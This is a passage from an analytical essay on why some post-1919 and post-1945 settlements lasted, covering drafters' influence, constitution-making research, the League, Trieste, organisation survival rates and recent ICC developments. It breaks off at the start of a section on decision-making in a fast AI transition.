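| Death penalty and no appeal | Life imprisonment at most, with appeals |

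The Rome Statute listed aggression as a crime but left its definition for later. Members agreed on a definition in 2010 and gave the International Criminal Court power over the crime from 17 July 2018. They also barred the court from prosecuting aggression by nationals of non-member countries unless the Security Council refers the case, although it can prosecute those nationals for war crimes committed on a member's territory.

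This limit mattered when Russia, which is not an ICC member, invaded Ukraine in 2022. The ICC issued an arrest warrant for President Vladimir Putin in 2023 over the deportation of children, but it could not charge him with starting the war, and Russia could veto a referral by the UN Security Council. *How Ukraine prosecutes the crime of aggression* (Zubova, 2026) reports that Ukrainian courts have convicted several people of aggression. No international court has convicted anyone of it since Tokyo.

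### The Ukraine tribunal and the sanctions on the ICC

In May 2026, 36 countries and the European Union created a special tribunal for aggression against Ukraine (Anderson, 2026, *The Special Tribunal for the Crime of Aggression enters its “skeleton phase”*). Ukraine gave the tribunal jurisdiction by delegating its own right to prosecute (Schophaus, 2026, *A Significant Precedent*). The tribunal needs 16 ratifications to begin work. Ukraine's parliament approved the tenth on 25 November, according to the Ukrainian news site h.ua. Of the four governments that wrote the Nuremberg Charter, only Britain is among the ten.

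The tribunal cannot try Putin while he is president, although investigators can build a case against him (Meanwhile in Ukraine's *Could Putin Stand Trial for Invading Ukraine?* (2026)). The Nuremberg Charter gave leaders no immunity from trial, but the Nuremberg defendants had lost power, and the Allies already had nearly all of them in custody.

The United States objects to the ICC's claim that it can try Americans and Israelis without their governments' consent. In August 2026 it imposed sanctions on the court's president, Tomoko Akane, and one of its senior trial lawyers. The court called the sanctions a "flagrant attack" on its independence (AFP, *ICC says US sanctions 'flagrant attack' on court independence*, 2026).

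On 9 October the United States extended the sanctions to the whole International Criminal Court (ICC) for the first time (Massoud, *US sanctions entire ICC for first time in Trump escalation*, 2026). Secretary of State Marco Rubio promised to dismantle the ICC "piece by piece" (AFP, *The US hits the ICC with sweeping sanctions*, 2026).

The United States gave the International Criminal Court and its supporters six months, until April 2027, to respond (Anderson, 2026, *US sanctions against the ICC*). Three of the court's judges were already suing the US government to overturn the sanctions on them personally, according to MLex's *International Criminal Court sanctioned by US as judges fight blacklisting*.

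## How much depended on the few people who drafted the terms

The heading "crimes against humanity" in the Nuremberg Charter probably came from Robert Jackson's visit to Hersch Lauterpacht in Cambridge. The draft already covered atrocities against civilians, so without the visit the judges would probably have applied much the same rule under a different name.

One way to judge how much a drafter mattered is to imagine another competent person in the same job, with the same orders, deadline and balance of force. If that person would probably have written something materially different, the term depended on its drafter. A difference is material if it changes who governs a place, who can block a decision or what people may legally do, so a new name for the same crime would not count.

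This test has to keep the orders the same, because almost anything could have turned out differently under another president or general. That makes the test narrow. For example, any official told to list the five permanent members would have listed France, because its seat depended more on a few leaders than on the people who wrote the text.

### From the veto to Ferozepur

The terms below run from the least open to the most open. The order is a judgement, and neighbouring rows could easily change places.

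| Term | Likely result with another drafter | How open |
|---|---|---|
| Great-power veto | A veto for at least the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain | Very little |
| Some division of Korea | A line somewhere, unless the Americans left the whole country to Soviet troops | Very little |
| No recipient for Taiwan in the 1951 treaty | The same gap, because Britain and the United States recognised different Chinese governments | Little |
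| IMF quotas of 1944 | A different formula with nearly the same results | Little |
| Crimes against humanity | The same acts, perhaps under another name | Little |
| Oder–Neisse line | Much the same border, because Soviet troops held the land | Little |
| Western edge of the Soviet zone in Germany | Possibly a line further east, if the Soviet government had accepted it | Some |
| Article 9 of Japan's constitution | A renunciation of war, as MacArthur had ordered, but perhaps one that also ruled out self-defence | Much |
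| The 38th parallel | Another line north of Seoul | Much |
| France's permanent seat | The same under the same orders, but a few leaders could easily have given different ones | Much |
| Japan's clause on equality in marriage | A general ban on sex discrimination, probably without detailed rules on marriage | Much |
| Ferozepur in Punjab | Quite possibly part of Pakistan | Very much |

Ferozepur shows how much depended on the drafter without requiring us to imagine a different one. Radcliffe placed the area in Pakistan on 8 August 1947 and in India on 12 August, under the same instructions. If Mountbatten persuaded him to make the change, the outcome depended on two people instead of one. The outcome in Gurdaspur was less open, since Wavell had already placed it in India the year before.

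An alternative is also on record for Korea, where Admiral Gardner wanted the dividing line at the 39th parallel. That line runs through the southern outskirts of Pyongyang and would have made a very different North Korea, although the Soviet government would probably have refused it.

The IMF quotas show that a drafter can be free to choose the terms and still have little effect on the result. Mikesell chose the weights in the quota formula, but White had already settled the ranking of countries, so another economist would have chosen different weights and arrived at about the same quotas. The weights may have mattered more later, when the formula was still in use but the wartime ranking had lost its purpose.

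In most of these cases, armies and money determined who would hold power, while the drafters had more freedom over the exact boundaries and wording. Their choices could still greatly affect the people who lived near a boundary.

### How haste increases a small group's influence

When time is short, fewer people can object. Bonesteel dictated his paragraph in half an hour. Hardly anyone could review it, and nobody had time to prepare a competing one. Gardner suggested an alternative within hours, but by then it had to replace a line that was already drafted.

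Working in haste, the drafters also relied on whatever maps and records they had. Rusk and Bonesteel chose a parallel because their map was too poor for them to follow provincial boundaries. Radcliffe had an unreliable wartime census and district borders drawn for other purposes. With another year, a boundary commission could have surveyed the canals and counted people again, giving its members better grounds for disagreeing with its chairman.

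A deadline can also turn a first draft into the default. *Baghdad, Tokyo, Kabul*, a comparison by Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton of constitutions written under occupation, describes how Japanese ministers received the American text as a basis for discussion in February 1946, but soon learned that it was the core of the new constitution and that they would have to justify any departure from it.

The ministers did win some changes to the American draft. The cabinet rejected a provision making the state the ultimate owner of all land, and MacArthur's staff gave way. Joji Matsumoto also used the translation into Japanese to make changes that he presented as stylistic. He left out the preamble and the Diet's control over the law on the imperial household, and he gave rights to Japanese nationals where the Americans had written of people in general. The final constitution includes the preamble and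 the Diet's role, but several of its articles on rights kept the word for nationals. Because the work was rushed, the translators also had some influence over the terms, at least until the Americans checked their work.

Ginsburg, Elkins and Blount (2009), in *Does the Process of Constitution-Making Matter?*, expect the people involved first to have disproportionate influence, because later participants tend to work from the existing text. But they add that early drafters may write what they think later participants will accept. A coming referendum can therefore restrain a drafter even if voters never reject anything. Radcliffe had no such restraint, because the party leaders had promised, before seeing his awards, to accept them.

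### Memoirs, preparation and superiors

Much of the evidence for the influence of small groups comes from their members. People remember their own work better than what others were doing elsewhere on the same problem, and publishers are less likely to publish a memoir by someone who made no difference. Historians and interviewers also look for the people who drafted terms that lasted. The half-hour in which Rusk helped choose the 38th parallel in Korea is famous, but few people have wanted to know who chose the 16th parallel in Indochina.

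National pride can distort the record in the same way. Cordell Hull, Roosevelt's Secretary of State, wrote in his memoirs that the text agreed at Dumbarton Oaks included all the essential points of the draft he had given the British and Soviet governments. Other American accounts also describe the UN Charter as almost entirely American. But van der Merwe and Hadshar find convincing evidence in Andrew Ehrhardt's history of the British Foreign Office that Britain repeatedly let the Americans take the credit. British officials wanted the American public to keep supporting the plan.

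Some memoirs understate their writers' influence. MacArthur wrote that Prime Minister Shidehara had suggested the renunciation of war in Japan's constitution, and Shidehara also claimed the idea. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because, as Elkins and colleagues explain, both governments had reasons to hide how much of the constitution was American. MacArthur wanted it to look legitimate in Japan and wanted the other Allies to believe that the matter was beyond his control. The Japanese cabinet did not want to appear to have lost control.

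Documents from the time are more reliable than later recollections. George Abell's letter of 8 August 1947 is enough to show that Radcliffe's line moved, whatever happened at the lunch Beaumont described 45 years later. Sirota's account of the argument over the marriage clause depends more on her memory, although the committee draft she signed survives.

Long preparation also limited what the drafters could change at San Francisco and Bretton Woods. Even the Americans who wrote Japan's constitution could draw on earlier work.

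In the same article, Elkins and colleagues measure how much of Japan's older constitutional tradition remained. For each pair of constitutions, they recorded which of 92 provisions on rights the two had in common and calculated a coefficient of similarity:

φ = (*ad* − *bc*) / √((*a* + *b*)(*a* + *c*)(*b* + *d*)(*c* + *d*))

Here *a* is the number of provisions that both constitutions contain, *d* is the number that neither contains, and *b* and *c* are the numbers that only one or the other contains. Complete agreement gives a score of 1 and complete disagreement gives −1. Of 63 constitutions in force by 1946, Japan's old constitution of 1889 was the most similar to its new one, and the US Constitution was the sixth most similar.

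This is surprising for a text that Americans wrote in secret, but the coefficient probably understates their influence. It depends only on whether a right appears, not on how well the constitution protects it, and the 1889 constitution let ordinary laws restrict most of the rights it granted. The coefficient also leaves out the largest change, which made the people sovereign instead of the emperor.

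Superiors also decided which drafts survived. Kades and his colleagues cut most of Sirota's provisions on welfare, and General Lincoln rejected the 39th parallel. White would presumably have told Mikesell to redo his calculations if the Soviet quota had come out larger than the British one. When a junior official's draft became law, it may only mean that the official had guessed correctly what superiors would accept.

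### Research on how constitutions are made

The best systematic evidence on drafting comes from national constitutions. Ginsburg and colleagues reviewed earlier research and added their own data on 806 constitutions adopted between 1789 and 2005. They identified who took part in making 460 of them. They also found start and end dates for 148 of a random sample of 150. Making these took 16 months on average, with a median of 10 and a standard deviation of 22, so a few very long cases pull up the average.

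Their measure covers much more than drafting time. It usually runs from when a government announces a new constitution, or voters elect the body that will write it, until the constitution is promulgated. By this measure Japan took about eight months, only slightly less than the median, though its first draft was unusually quick. Romania was much faster in 1938, when a new cabinet announced a constitution on 12 February and the king promulgated it on 27 February, after a referendum with oral voting under a state of siege.

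The same data offer some evidence that who drafts a constitution affects its content. Ginsburg and colleagues scored how much power each constitution gave the legislature, from 0 to 1. Constitutions made mainly by presidents, monarchs or other executives averaged 0.30, compared with 0.37 for those made by legislatures and 0.38 for those made by specially elected assemblies. Executives seem to give legislatures less power, while legislatures show no sign of favouring themselves. Ginsburg and colleagues warn, however, that a country's politics may determine both who writes the constitution and what it contains.

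Ginsburg and his co-authors did not test whether quickly written constitutions last for less time. Neither did *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, 2007), which covered 792 constitutions from 1789 onward. Their average lifespan was 17 years, and only about 19 per cent could be expected to last 50 years. Constitutions approved by a referendum or an elected convention tended to last longer in democracies but not in dictatorships. The researchers could measure only indirectly how many groups took part in the drafting, and those measures gave only marginal results.

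Ease of amendment mattered much more. A constitution that was easier to amend than most had an estimated 70 per cent chance of lasting 50 years, compared with 13 per cent for one that was harder to amend than most. Short constitutions were also slightly less likely to last than long ones. These averages are a poor guide to any single case. Japan's constitution is short and hard to amend, but it has been in force since 1947.

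Constitutions written during or soon after a military occupation are a closer comparison for Japan. In their study of occupied countries, Elkins and colleagues found 42 such constitutions, with a life expectancy of about 13 years. Of the few that outlasted the occupation, half were gone within two years of its end. But Ginsburg and colleagues report that the difference in lifespan from other constitutions disappears after controlling for other causes. Foreign authorship may therefore shorten a constitution's life less than the war and upheaval that usually come with it.

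Other researchers have studied whether public participation makes countries more democratic, rather than whether it makes their constitutions last. Eisenstadt, LeVan and Maboudi (2015) examined 138 constitutions adopted between 1974 and 2011 and found that participation in the drafting helped much more than a referendum at the end. Gabriel Negretto, who discusses his book in an exchange with Smith, concludes instead that cooperation among elected leaders from different parties helps liberal democracy.

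Researchers disagree about what counts as participation. Eisenstadt's *Being There Is Half the Battle* lists Iceland in 2010, Egypt in 2012 and Chile in 2016 as the three most widespread participatory efforts ever. All three failed, and Egypt's constitution survived for no more than about six months. Yet Aydin-Cakir's *Duration of the constitution-making process as an indicator of post-constitutional political uncertainty* describes public participation in Egypt as very limited. Thousands of Egyptians commented online, but their comments may have had little influence.

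Aydin-Cakir's study is the most direct test of the effect of drafting speed. It covers the most recent constitutions of 140 countries, adopted between 1945 and 2018, and counts how many of six guarantees of judicial independence each contains. Constitutions written in a few months had about two guarantees, compared with almost three for those that took three years. Aydin-Cakir treats a long process mainly as a sign that no single group could dictate the text, so a dominant party might produce no more guarantees by taking longer. Constitutions with strong guarantees also don't necessarily last. Tunisia took about two years to draft its 2014 constitution, which had strong protections for judges, but replaced it in 2022.

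These studies are of little use for understanding treaties and borders, because a country can replace its own constitution, as most eventually do, but cannot replace the UN Charter or move an international border by a vote at home. The data also leave out drafts that never became constitutions, so they cannot show how often a slow process fails to produce one. Among the postwar settlements, at least, how quickly the terms were drafted was a poor predictor of how long they lasted. American officers chose the 38th parallel in a night, while experts spent more than two years on the Bretton Woods exchange-rate rules. The division of Korea has outlasted those rules by more than fifty years.

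## Why the 1919 settlement fell and much of the 1945 order lasted

The postwar cases suggest six possible reasons, other than drafting speed, why some terms lasted. Some rules, such as the UN veto, were very hard to change. Armies defended some boundaries, as in Korea. Expulsion removed most of the people east of the Oder and Neisse who might have voted to rejoin Germany. Japan's land reform created millions of landowners whose votes the government needed. The IMF took on new work, and Japanese governments reinterpreted Article 9, without first amending the text. The Korean armistice has lasted partly because nobody can agree on what should replace it.

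These explanations were drawn from the same cases they fit, so the fit is weak evidence for them. The settlement after the First World War is a better test because many of the same governments faced similar problems then, and most of what they agreed on had collapsed by 1940.

### Five months in Paris

The peace conference opened on 18 January 1919, and Germany signed the Treaty of Versailles on 28 June, but the Allies had been preparing for much longer. In 1917 President Woodrow Wilson set up a secret group of experts, the Inquiry, to plan for the peace. Van der Merwe and Hadshar write that it had 150 people and that its research director, the journalist Walter Lippmann, was 28. Britain and France had their own teams of historians and geographers. In Paris, Allied specialists sat on commissions that drew many of the new borders in central Europe, and the leaders usually accepted the borders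 they drew.

A commission under Wilson took only ten meetings, between 3 and 13 February, to produce a full draft of the Covenant, the founding text of the League of Nations. The conference then revised it until late April.

Germany had no part in drafting the treaty. The Allies handed its delegates the draft on 7 May, allowed about three weeks for written comments, changed a few terms and threatened to resume the war if Germany refused to sign. The settlement did not fail for lack of experts; critics even mocked the plans for the League as "the professors' peace". Haste does not explain the failure well either, since the Allies had done far more work on Europe's borders in 1919 than the Americans did on Korea's in 1945.

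### The Senate's vote and the League's rules

The treaty needed the support of two-thirds of the US senators voting. Republicans had won both houses of Congress in November 1918, and many of them objected to Article 10 of the Covenant, which committed members to protect one another's territory. Senator Henry Cabot Lodge proposed reservations, one of which left it to Congress to decide in each case whether the United States would act. Wilson urged Democrats to vote against the treaty with these reservations, and 23 of them did. On 19 March 1920 the Senate voted 49 to 35 in favour, seven votes short of two-thirds.

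The Senate's refusal also deprived France of a separate promise of help. Britain and the United States had each agreed to defend France against a German attack, and in return France had given up its demand to separate the Rhineland from Germany. The Senate never voted on the American promise, and the British one depended on it, so both lapsed.

The League's rules were hard to change. Under Article 26 of the Covenant, an amendment needed ratification by every country on the League's Council and by a majority of all members. One great power on the Council could therefore block a change, much as a permanent member of the Security Council can today. This protected the Covenant's text, but members could still leave the League on two years' notice. Japan and Germany gave notice in 1933, and Italy did so in 1937. The League also failed to stop Japan's invasion of Manchuria and Italy's invasion of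 Ethiopia.

*When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?* finds that organisations are more likely to die when a larger share of their members withdraws. The League fits this pattern, although the departures were probably as much a symptom of its weakness as a cause. It dissolved in April 1946 and transferred several of its functions to the UN.

American planners in the 1940s tried to avoid Wilson's mistake. Van der Merwe and Hadshar describe how Roosevelt brought Republicans into the early work on the UN. Both houses of Congress passed resolutions supporting an international organisation in autumn 1943, before there was a text to object to. John Foster Dulles, who later negotiated the Japanese peace treaty, was among the Republicans who played a major role in the UN negotiations.

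### From the Ruhr to the Rhineland

The Treaty of Versailles made Germany liable for war damage but left the amount to be decided later. In May 1921 the Allies set it at 132 billion gold marks, about $33 billion, and divided the debt into three classes of bonds.

| Bonds | Amount | When Germany had to pay |
|---|---|---|
| A | 12 billion gold marks | On a fixed schedule |
| B | 38 billion gold marks | On a fixed schedule |
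| C | 82 billion gold marks | Only if the Allies later decided that Germany could afford it |

Allied experts did not expect Germany ever to pay the C bonds, so the working figure was 50 billion marks. The larger total, which included the C bonds, let French and British leaders tell voters that Germany would pay for the war, and let German politicians tell theirs that the debt was impossible to pay. By the time payments effectively ended in 1932, Germany had paid roughly 20 billion marks, and American loans had covered much of that.

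French and Belgian taxpayers gained from reparations but could not vote in Germany, where the government had to collect the money from people who almost all thought the debt unjust. No German party could win an election by defending it. In Japan, by contrast, the new landowners could vote for the government that would decide whether they kept their farms.

In January 1923, after Germany fell behind on reparations deliveries of coal and timber, French and Belgian troops occupied the Ruhr, Germany's main industrial region. The German government printed money to pay workers not to cooperate, which turned severe inflation into hyperinflation. It ended the resistance that September, but France gained little. Britain had disapproved of the occupation, the franc fell, and the Dawes Plan of 1924 reduced Germany's annual payments and made it harder for France to act alone again.

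Enforcement then weakened step by step. Allied inspectors left Germany in 1927, although they knew it was evading the limits on its army. The last occupation troops left the Rhineland in June 1930, nearly five years ahead of the treaty's schedule. In March 1936 Hitler sent soldiers into the Rhineland, which the treaty had demilitarised. The French army was much larger than the force he sent, but France did not drive it out because French commanders overestimated German strength, the government faced an election within weeks and Britain would not support a war over the issue.

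For most of this period, there were armies that could have upheld the settlement, but no government was willing to use them without allies. The balance of power in 1919 was also unusually temporary. Germany had been defeated and Russia was in a civil war, so the Allies fixed the borders of eastern Europe when its two strongest countries were at their weakest. Both accepted most of those borders by treaty, but only under pressure, and both later recovered.

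The collapse was not certain from the start. In the German election of May 1928 the Nazis won less than 3 per cent of the vote. In July 1932, with millions unemployed, they won 37 per cent. Without the Depression, a German government might well have gone on revising the treaty by negotiation.

### The terms of 1919–23 that survived

The settlement as a whole fell, but several of its parts are still in force.

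| Term | Fate |
|---|---|
| Reparations schedule, 1921 | Effectively ended in 1932 |
| Demilitarised Rhineland, 1919 | Ended by German troops in 1936 |
| German–Polish border, 1919–22 | Destroyed in 1939; the postwar border is much further west |
| League of Nations, 1920 | Dissolved in 1946, with some functions passing to the UN |
| International Labour Organization, 1919 | Still operating |
| German–Danish border, 1920 | Still in place |
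| Hungary's borders, 1920 | Changed between 1938 and 1941, then restored almost exactly |
| Turkey's peace settlement, 1923 | Mostly in force |

The International Labour Organization (ILO), which sets standards for working conditions, was created by the Treaty of Versailles. It survived partly because it could separate from the League. The United States joined it in 1934 without joining the League, and its staff moved to Montreal in 1940. In 1944 its members adopted a broader statement of aims, and two years later it became a specialised agency of the UN. Employers' and workers' delegates vote alongside governments, so it had supporters in each country who gained from keeping it. The United States left in 1977 and returned in 1980. *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?* finds that many regional powers return to organizations they have left, often after reforms.

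Denmark's border with Germany had local consent. In early 1920, voters in northern Schleswig chose Denmark and those further south chose Germany, and the Allies drew the border between them. Hitler left the border in place even after Germany occupied all of Denmark in 1940.

The 1920 Treaty of Trianon took about two-thirds of Hungary's territory and left some three million Hungarians in neighbouring countries. Between 1938 and 1941 Hungary recovered large areas with German and Italian help. The peace treaty of 1947 restored the borders from before these gains, apart from three villages that went to Czechoslovakia. The 1920 borders therefore survived because Hungary was defeated a second time and Soviet troops then kept it and most of its neighbours under control. Most of the Hungarians in neighbouring countries stayed there, so the borders did not depend on moving populations.

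In 1920 the Ottoman government signed the Treaty of Sèvres, which would have divided much of Anatolia, but nationalists under Mustafa Kemal rejected it, fought on and defeated the Greek army in 1922. The Allies then negotiated a new treaty at Lausanne with the nationalist government, which had its own army. An agreement made there in January 1923 required Greece and Turkey to exchange minorities. About 1.2 million Orthodox Christians left Turkey, many of them before the agreement, and close to 400,000 Muslims left Greece. Governments later changed parts of the settlement by consent, as in 1936, when a new convention let Turkey put troops back on the straits between the Mediterranean and the Black Sea.

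Lausanne involved both an army on the ground and population transfers, so it can't be used to separate those two explanations. It also differed from Versailles in that Turkey had won enough of what it wanted to prefer the treaty to another war, while Germany wanted to revise its treaty from the day it signed.

### What was different after 1945

In November 1918 Germany's army was still on foreign soil, and many Germans later believed that it had never lost. In May 1945 Allied troops occupied the whole country, and there was no German government left to blame for signing. The victors could also change German institutions directly instead of relying on a hostile government to carry out their terms.

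American troops left Germany in January 1923 but stayed after 1945, although Roosevelt had expected to bring them home within about two years. Their numbers fell quickly at first, but the quarrel with the Soviet Union, especially its blockade of West Berlin in 1948–49, led the United States to commit itself to Europe's defence in the North Atlantic Treaty of April 1949, which created NATO.

The economic terms were also milder than in 1919. The United States gave western Europe about $13 billion under the Marshall Plan. In 1953 West Germany's creditors cut its foreign debts by about half and postponed most reparations claims until a final peace settlement. West Germany's economy grew by about 8 per cent a year in the 1950s, so voters had much less reason than in 1932 to support a party that wanted to overturn the existing order.

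Nuclear weapons probably also helped the 1945 order last, but mainly in later years. By the time the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, both German states were taking shape, the line through Korea separated two governments, and NATO existed. Nuclear weapons made these arrangements more dangerous to challenge by force, but did not create them.

### American self-restraint and the balance of force

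The best-known explanation of why the western part of the order lasted is that the United States limited its own power. Ikenberry (2000) argues in *After Victory* that the winner of a great war can dominate the other countries, abandon them, or build an order they will accept. Weaker countries fear both domination and abandonment. If the winner joins institutions that make it consult others and follow rules, it eases both fears, and those countries have less reason to resist it or form an alliance against it. In return, the winner gets rules that may keep favouring it after its lead has shrunk.

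On this theory, the bargain works best when the winner is far ahead in power and the countries involved are democracies. A large lead lets the winner give up some immediate gains for later ones. Democracies make more credible promises because outsiders can follow their debates and try to influence them. Both conditions were met more fully in 1945 than in 1919.

Ikenberry thinks a similar bargain was within reach in 1919, and blames its failure largely on Wilson's stubbornness and on missed opportunities. The Senate's vote supports him on League membership, which fell only seven votes short. But membership might not have saved the settlement, because the United States would have promised little under Lodge's reservations and was already bringing its troops home.

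Trachtenberg (2025), in *The Rules-Based International Order*, disputes both the history and the theory. Roosevelt began with a plan for four powers to police the world, rather than for a community of democracies. In 1942 he told the Soviet foreign minister that every other country, even France, should be disarmed. A country that threatened the peace could be blockaded and, if it still resisted, bombed. In July 1945 Truman remarked that there would be "a Slav Europe for a long time to come" and did not think it so bad. Trachtenberg argues that peace in Europe came from an eventual understanding with the Soviet Union, in which each side respected the other's power and basic interests.

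The two accounts also differ over NATO. Trachtenberg accepts that it made the American commitment to Europe firmer, but finds little sign that it restrained the United States. During the Berlin crisis of 1958–62, American officials planned with Britain and France for a possible loss of access to the city, but were prepared to act alone and had a separate American command in Europe for that purpose. When allies did stop an American plan, they used their political weight, as when France refused in 1954 to ratify a treaty for a European army that the United States badly wanted. Schweller, in *The Problem of International Order Revisited*, is also sceptical that institutions can bind a leading power in the way Ikenberry describes.

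The end of the Cold War helps separate the two explanations. If a common threat alone had held the western institutions together, they should have weakened after 1991. The Soviet-led Warsaw Pact dissolved that year, but NATO took in new members. This supports Ikenberry, who admits that the effect of institutions is hard to measure during the Cold War, when the same countries had another reason to cooperate. But the United States was still by far NATO's strongest member and kept its troops in Europe, so institutions may not be the only reason the alliance lasted.

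Military force clearly explains the borders in Germany, Poland and Korea better than institutions do. These borders ran between the two camps or inside the Soviet one, and Ikenberry's argument is mostly about relations among the industrial democracies. Institutions probably made cooperation among those democracies easier to sustain, though they did not constrain the United States very much. When the IMF's exchange-rate rules became too burdensome in 1971, Nixon broke them over a weekend, and the IMF survived because the other members preferred to adapt it.

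### Trieste and the limits on German industry

Many of the victors' arrangements after 1945 also failed. Austria's occupation zones disappeared, the Saar rejoined Germany, and the planned International Trade Organization never opened. In Japan, the shift in American occupation policy known as the reverse course ended most of the company break-ups.

Italy and Yugoslavia both claimed the port of Trieste. The peace treaty with Italy, which took effect in September 1947, made the city and its surroundings a Free Territory under the protection of the UN Security Council. The Council was to appoint a governor, but its members could not agree on one, so British and American troops ran the northern zone, which included the city, and Yugoslav troops ran the southern one.

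The western powers soon stopped wanting the Free Territory of Trieste to work. In March 1948, weeks before an Italian election that the Communists had a chance of winning, the United States, Britain and France announced that they favoured returning it to Italy. By 1949 the Soviet Union was pressing for a governor to be appointed, which the western governments refused. In October 1954 Italy took over the northern zone and Yugoslavia kept the southern one, with small changes to the line between them. A treaty made the division permanent in 1975.

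The Free Territory of Trieste had a permanent legal status that only the UN Security Council could change, but no government, army or party of any size depended on keeping it. The line between its two zones was a temporary military boundary, and most of it is now an international border. Because the Council was deadlocked, the permanent arrangement was never fully carried out, and the temporary line stayed in place for seven years. So the lack of an agreed alternative helps preserve whatever arrangement is already in place, which may not be the one in the treaty.

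The Allies had overwhelming force to back their limits on German industry. In March 1946 the four occupying powers agreed to limit German heavy industry to about half its 1938 level and steel production to 5.8 million tons a year. But the British and American zones could not pay for their own food without exports, so British and American taxpayers had to pay for it. In August 1947 the two governments nearly doubled the steel limit for their zones. In 1950, as the Korean War raised demand for steel, the Allies allowed West German production to exceed a later limit.

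In 1952, the European Coal and Steel Community replaced the last controls on steel and put the coal and steel industries of West Germany, France and four other countries under common rules. This gave France some assurance about German steel and gave West Germany equal treatment. The occupiers could still have enforced their original limits, but they no longer wanted to because the limits had become expensive and West Germany had become useful.

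This evidence and the failures of the 1920s narrow the possible explanations. Entrenchment did not preserve the League or the Free Territory, nor did armies preserve the limits on German industry. Moving populations helped the Lausanne settlement last, but the settlement with Hungary lasted without it. The lasting terms most often had at least one government that was able to defend them and still found them worth the burden, and opponents who were too weak to overturn them or had come to accept them. Domestic beneficiaries and flexible rules mattered mainly because they kept that burden light. This explanation relies partly on hindsight, because it is easier to see that a government valued an arrangement once the arrangement has lasted.

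### How often organisations die

A handful of cases cannot show how unusual the survivors are, but there is a good count for international organisations. In *Death of international organizations*, Eilstrup-Sangiovanni (2018) collected 561 organisations founded between 1815 and 2005 and checked whether each still existed in 2015. To qualify, an organisation needed at least three member states, a permanent headquarters or secretariat, and regular meetings and budgets. An organisation counted as dead if its members had dissolved, merged or replaced it, if its treaty had expired, or if it had been inactive for more than ten years.

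By 2015, 218 of the 561 international organisations (39 per cent) had ceased to exist, after lasting an average of 23 years. That average leaves out the 343 that still existed, so it is not the average lifespan of an international organisation. Forty-seven, or about 8 per cent of the 561, ended within ten years of their founding.

Cooperation sometimes continued after an organisation ended. Of the 561 organisations, members replaced 61 with successors, as they did the League of Nations, and merged 40 into others. Only about a fifth of the 561 ended through dissolution, expiry or inactivity with no formal successor.

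To find out what made death more likely, Eilstrup-Sangiovanni used a proportional hazards model. It treats the risk of death at age *t* as a baseline risk multiplied by the effects of an organisation's features:

Risk(*t*) = baseline(*t*) × exp(*b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + …)

Each *x* is a feature, such as having only European members, and each *b* is its estimated effect. For European organisations *b* was 1.975, so at any given age they were about seven times as likely to die as global ones (exp(1.975) ≈ 7). Much of this difference reflects replacement, since the estimate fell to 0.845 and was no longer statistically significant when successions and mergers were not counted as deaths.

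Each extra member had an effect of −0.032, so ten more members were associated with a risk about 27 per cent lower. This probably overstates the benefit of size, because the count dates from when an organisation ended or, for survivors, from about 2015, and organisations that lasted longer had more time to recruit.

The First World War gives a cleaner comparison because it affected organisations whose size in 1914 was already known. Of the 47 that existed when the war began, 16 had ceased to exist by 1929.

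| Type of organisation in 1914 | Number | Dead by 1929 |
|---|---|---|
| Global membership | 25 | 4 |
| European membership | 12 | 9 |
| Technical | 19 | 2 |
| Economic | 10 | 6 |
| Security | 2 | 2 |

The bodies that survived had an average of 14 members in 1914, and those that did not had 7. The groups are small and overlap, but they suggest that being large, global and uncontroversial helped a body survive. The commission for navigation on the Rhine, which dates from the settlement of 1815, was neither global nor uncontroversial, but it lasted because governments reorganized it after the war. They moved its headquarters from Mannheim to Strasbourg, which was French again, and admitted Britain, Italy and Belgium.

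By these measures, the UN and the IMF began with good prospects. Both had wide membership from the start, and both were important, which also seems to help. *The Death of Major International Organizations* finds that major organisations die at considerably lower rates than minor ones, though it identifies 21 major ones that have died since 1815. This makes the survival of the UN and the IMF less surprising than the overall figure of 39 per cent suggests. *What Kills International Organizations?* finds that outside shocks are a leading cause of death, and neither organisation has faced a war between the great powers.

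### Borders that follow older lines

*The Making of the Territorial Order* (Carter and Goemans, 2011) provides the closest thing to a base rate for borders. It compares the new international borders that secession, partition and force produced in the twentieth century with earlier internal and external boundaries. The new borders mostly followed these older lines, and nationality or defensible terrain explained less of where they were drawn.

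New borders that followed older lines led to fewer territorial disputes, and the disputes that did arise were less likely to turn violent. Researchers give two reasons. An existing boundary makes agreement easier because both sides can point to it in a negotiation. Afterwards, officials and residents already know where it runs and whose police and courts apply.

Some of the postwar cases fit this pattern. In Punjab, where Radcliffe mostly used existing administrative boundaries, India and Pakistan have returned the land they captured. In Kashmir, where the ceasefire line followed the positions of two armies, they have kept fighting over it. The 38th parallel followed no earlier boundary, and war broke out across it within five years. Trianon also fits, since the land Hungary retook between 1938 and 1941 lay across new borders that had cut through the old kingdom, while its older boundary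 with Croatia along the Drava stayed in place.

But a border can be violent and still last, as Korea's division has. Governments may also choose an old boundary because they already get on well enough to agree on it, and those good relations would then explain some of the later peace. The peacemakers of 1919 often drew borders for strategic, economic or ethnic reasons, so the general pattern fits those borders less well than it fits the borders of former colonies.

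### How famous survivors mislead

Research on why institutions last usually starts with ones that did. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni points out that the large literature on why NATO survived the Cold War contains few comparisons with alliances that dissolved once the threat had passed. Without them, nobody can tell whether the features that supposedly saved NATO were also present in the alliances that dissolved.

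Suppose governments make 100 arrangements and entrench 60 of them, and entrenchment has no effect on survival. If 40 per cent of each group survive, 24 of the survivors will be entrenched and 16 will not. Someone who studies only the survivors may conclude that entrenchment made them last, because most of them were entrenched. They can see the mistake only by including the 60 arrangements that failed, which shows that both groups survived at the same rate.

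The difference between the settlements of 1919 and 1945 is smaller when they are compared term by term than when each is judged as a whole. Some terms of the first settlement lasted, including the ILO and the Danish border. The second also had terms that did not last, such as the Free Territory of Trieste and the limits on German steel. The contrast is still real, because the terms that failed after 1919 included those meant to prevent another war between the great powers.

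Studying only famous arrangements also makes international institutions look less durable than they are, because people remember the ones that governments fought over. Fourteen of the organisations that existed in 1914 were still operating a century later, and most of them did technical or administrative work. They include the Universal Postal Union, founded in 1874, and the International Bureau of Weights and Measures, founded in 1875. Both have lasted longer than the League and the Bretton Woods exchange rates.

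## What the postwar record suggests about decisions in a fast AI transition

The League of Nations had almost twenty years to succeed or fail, and the Bretton Woods planners had more than two years to prepare. Some researchers expect AI to speed up technological change so much that governments would have far less time to design arrangements and discover their flaws.

### A century in a decade

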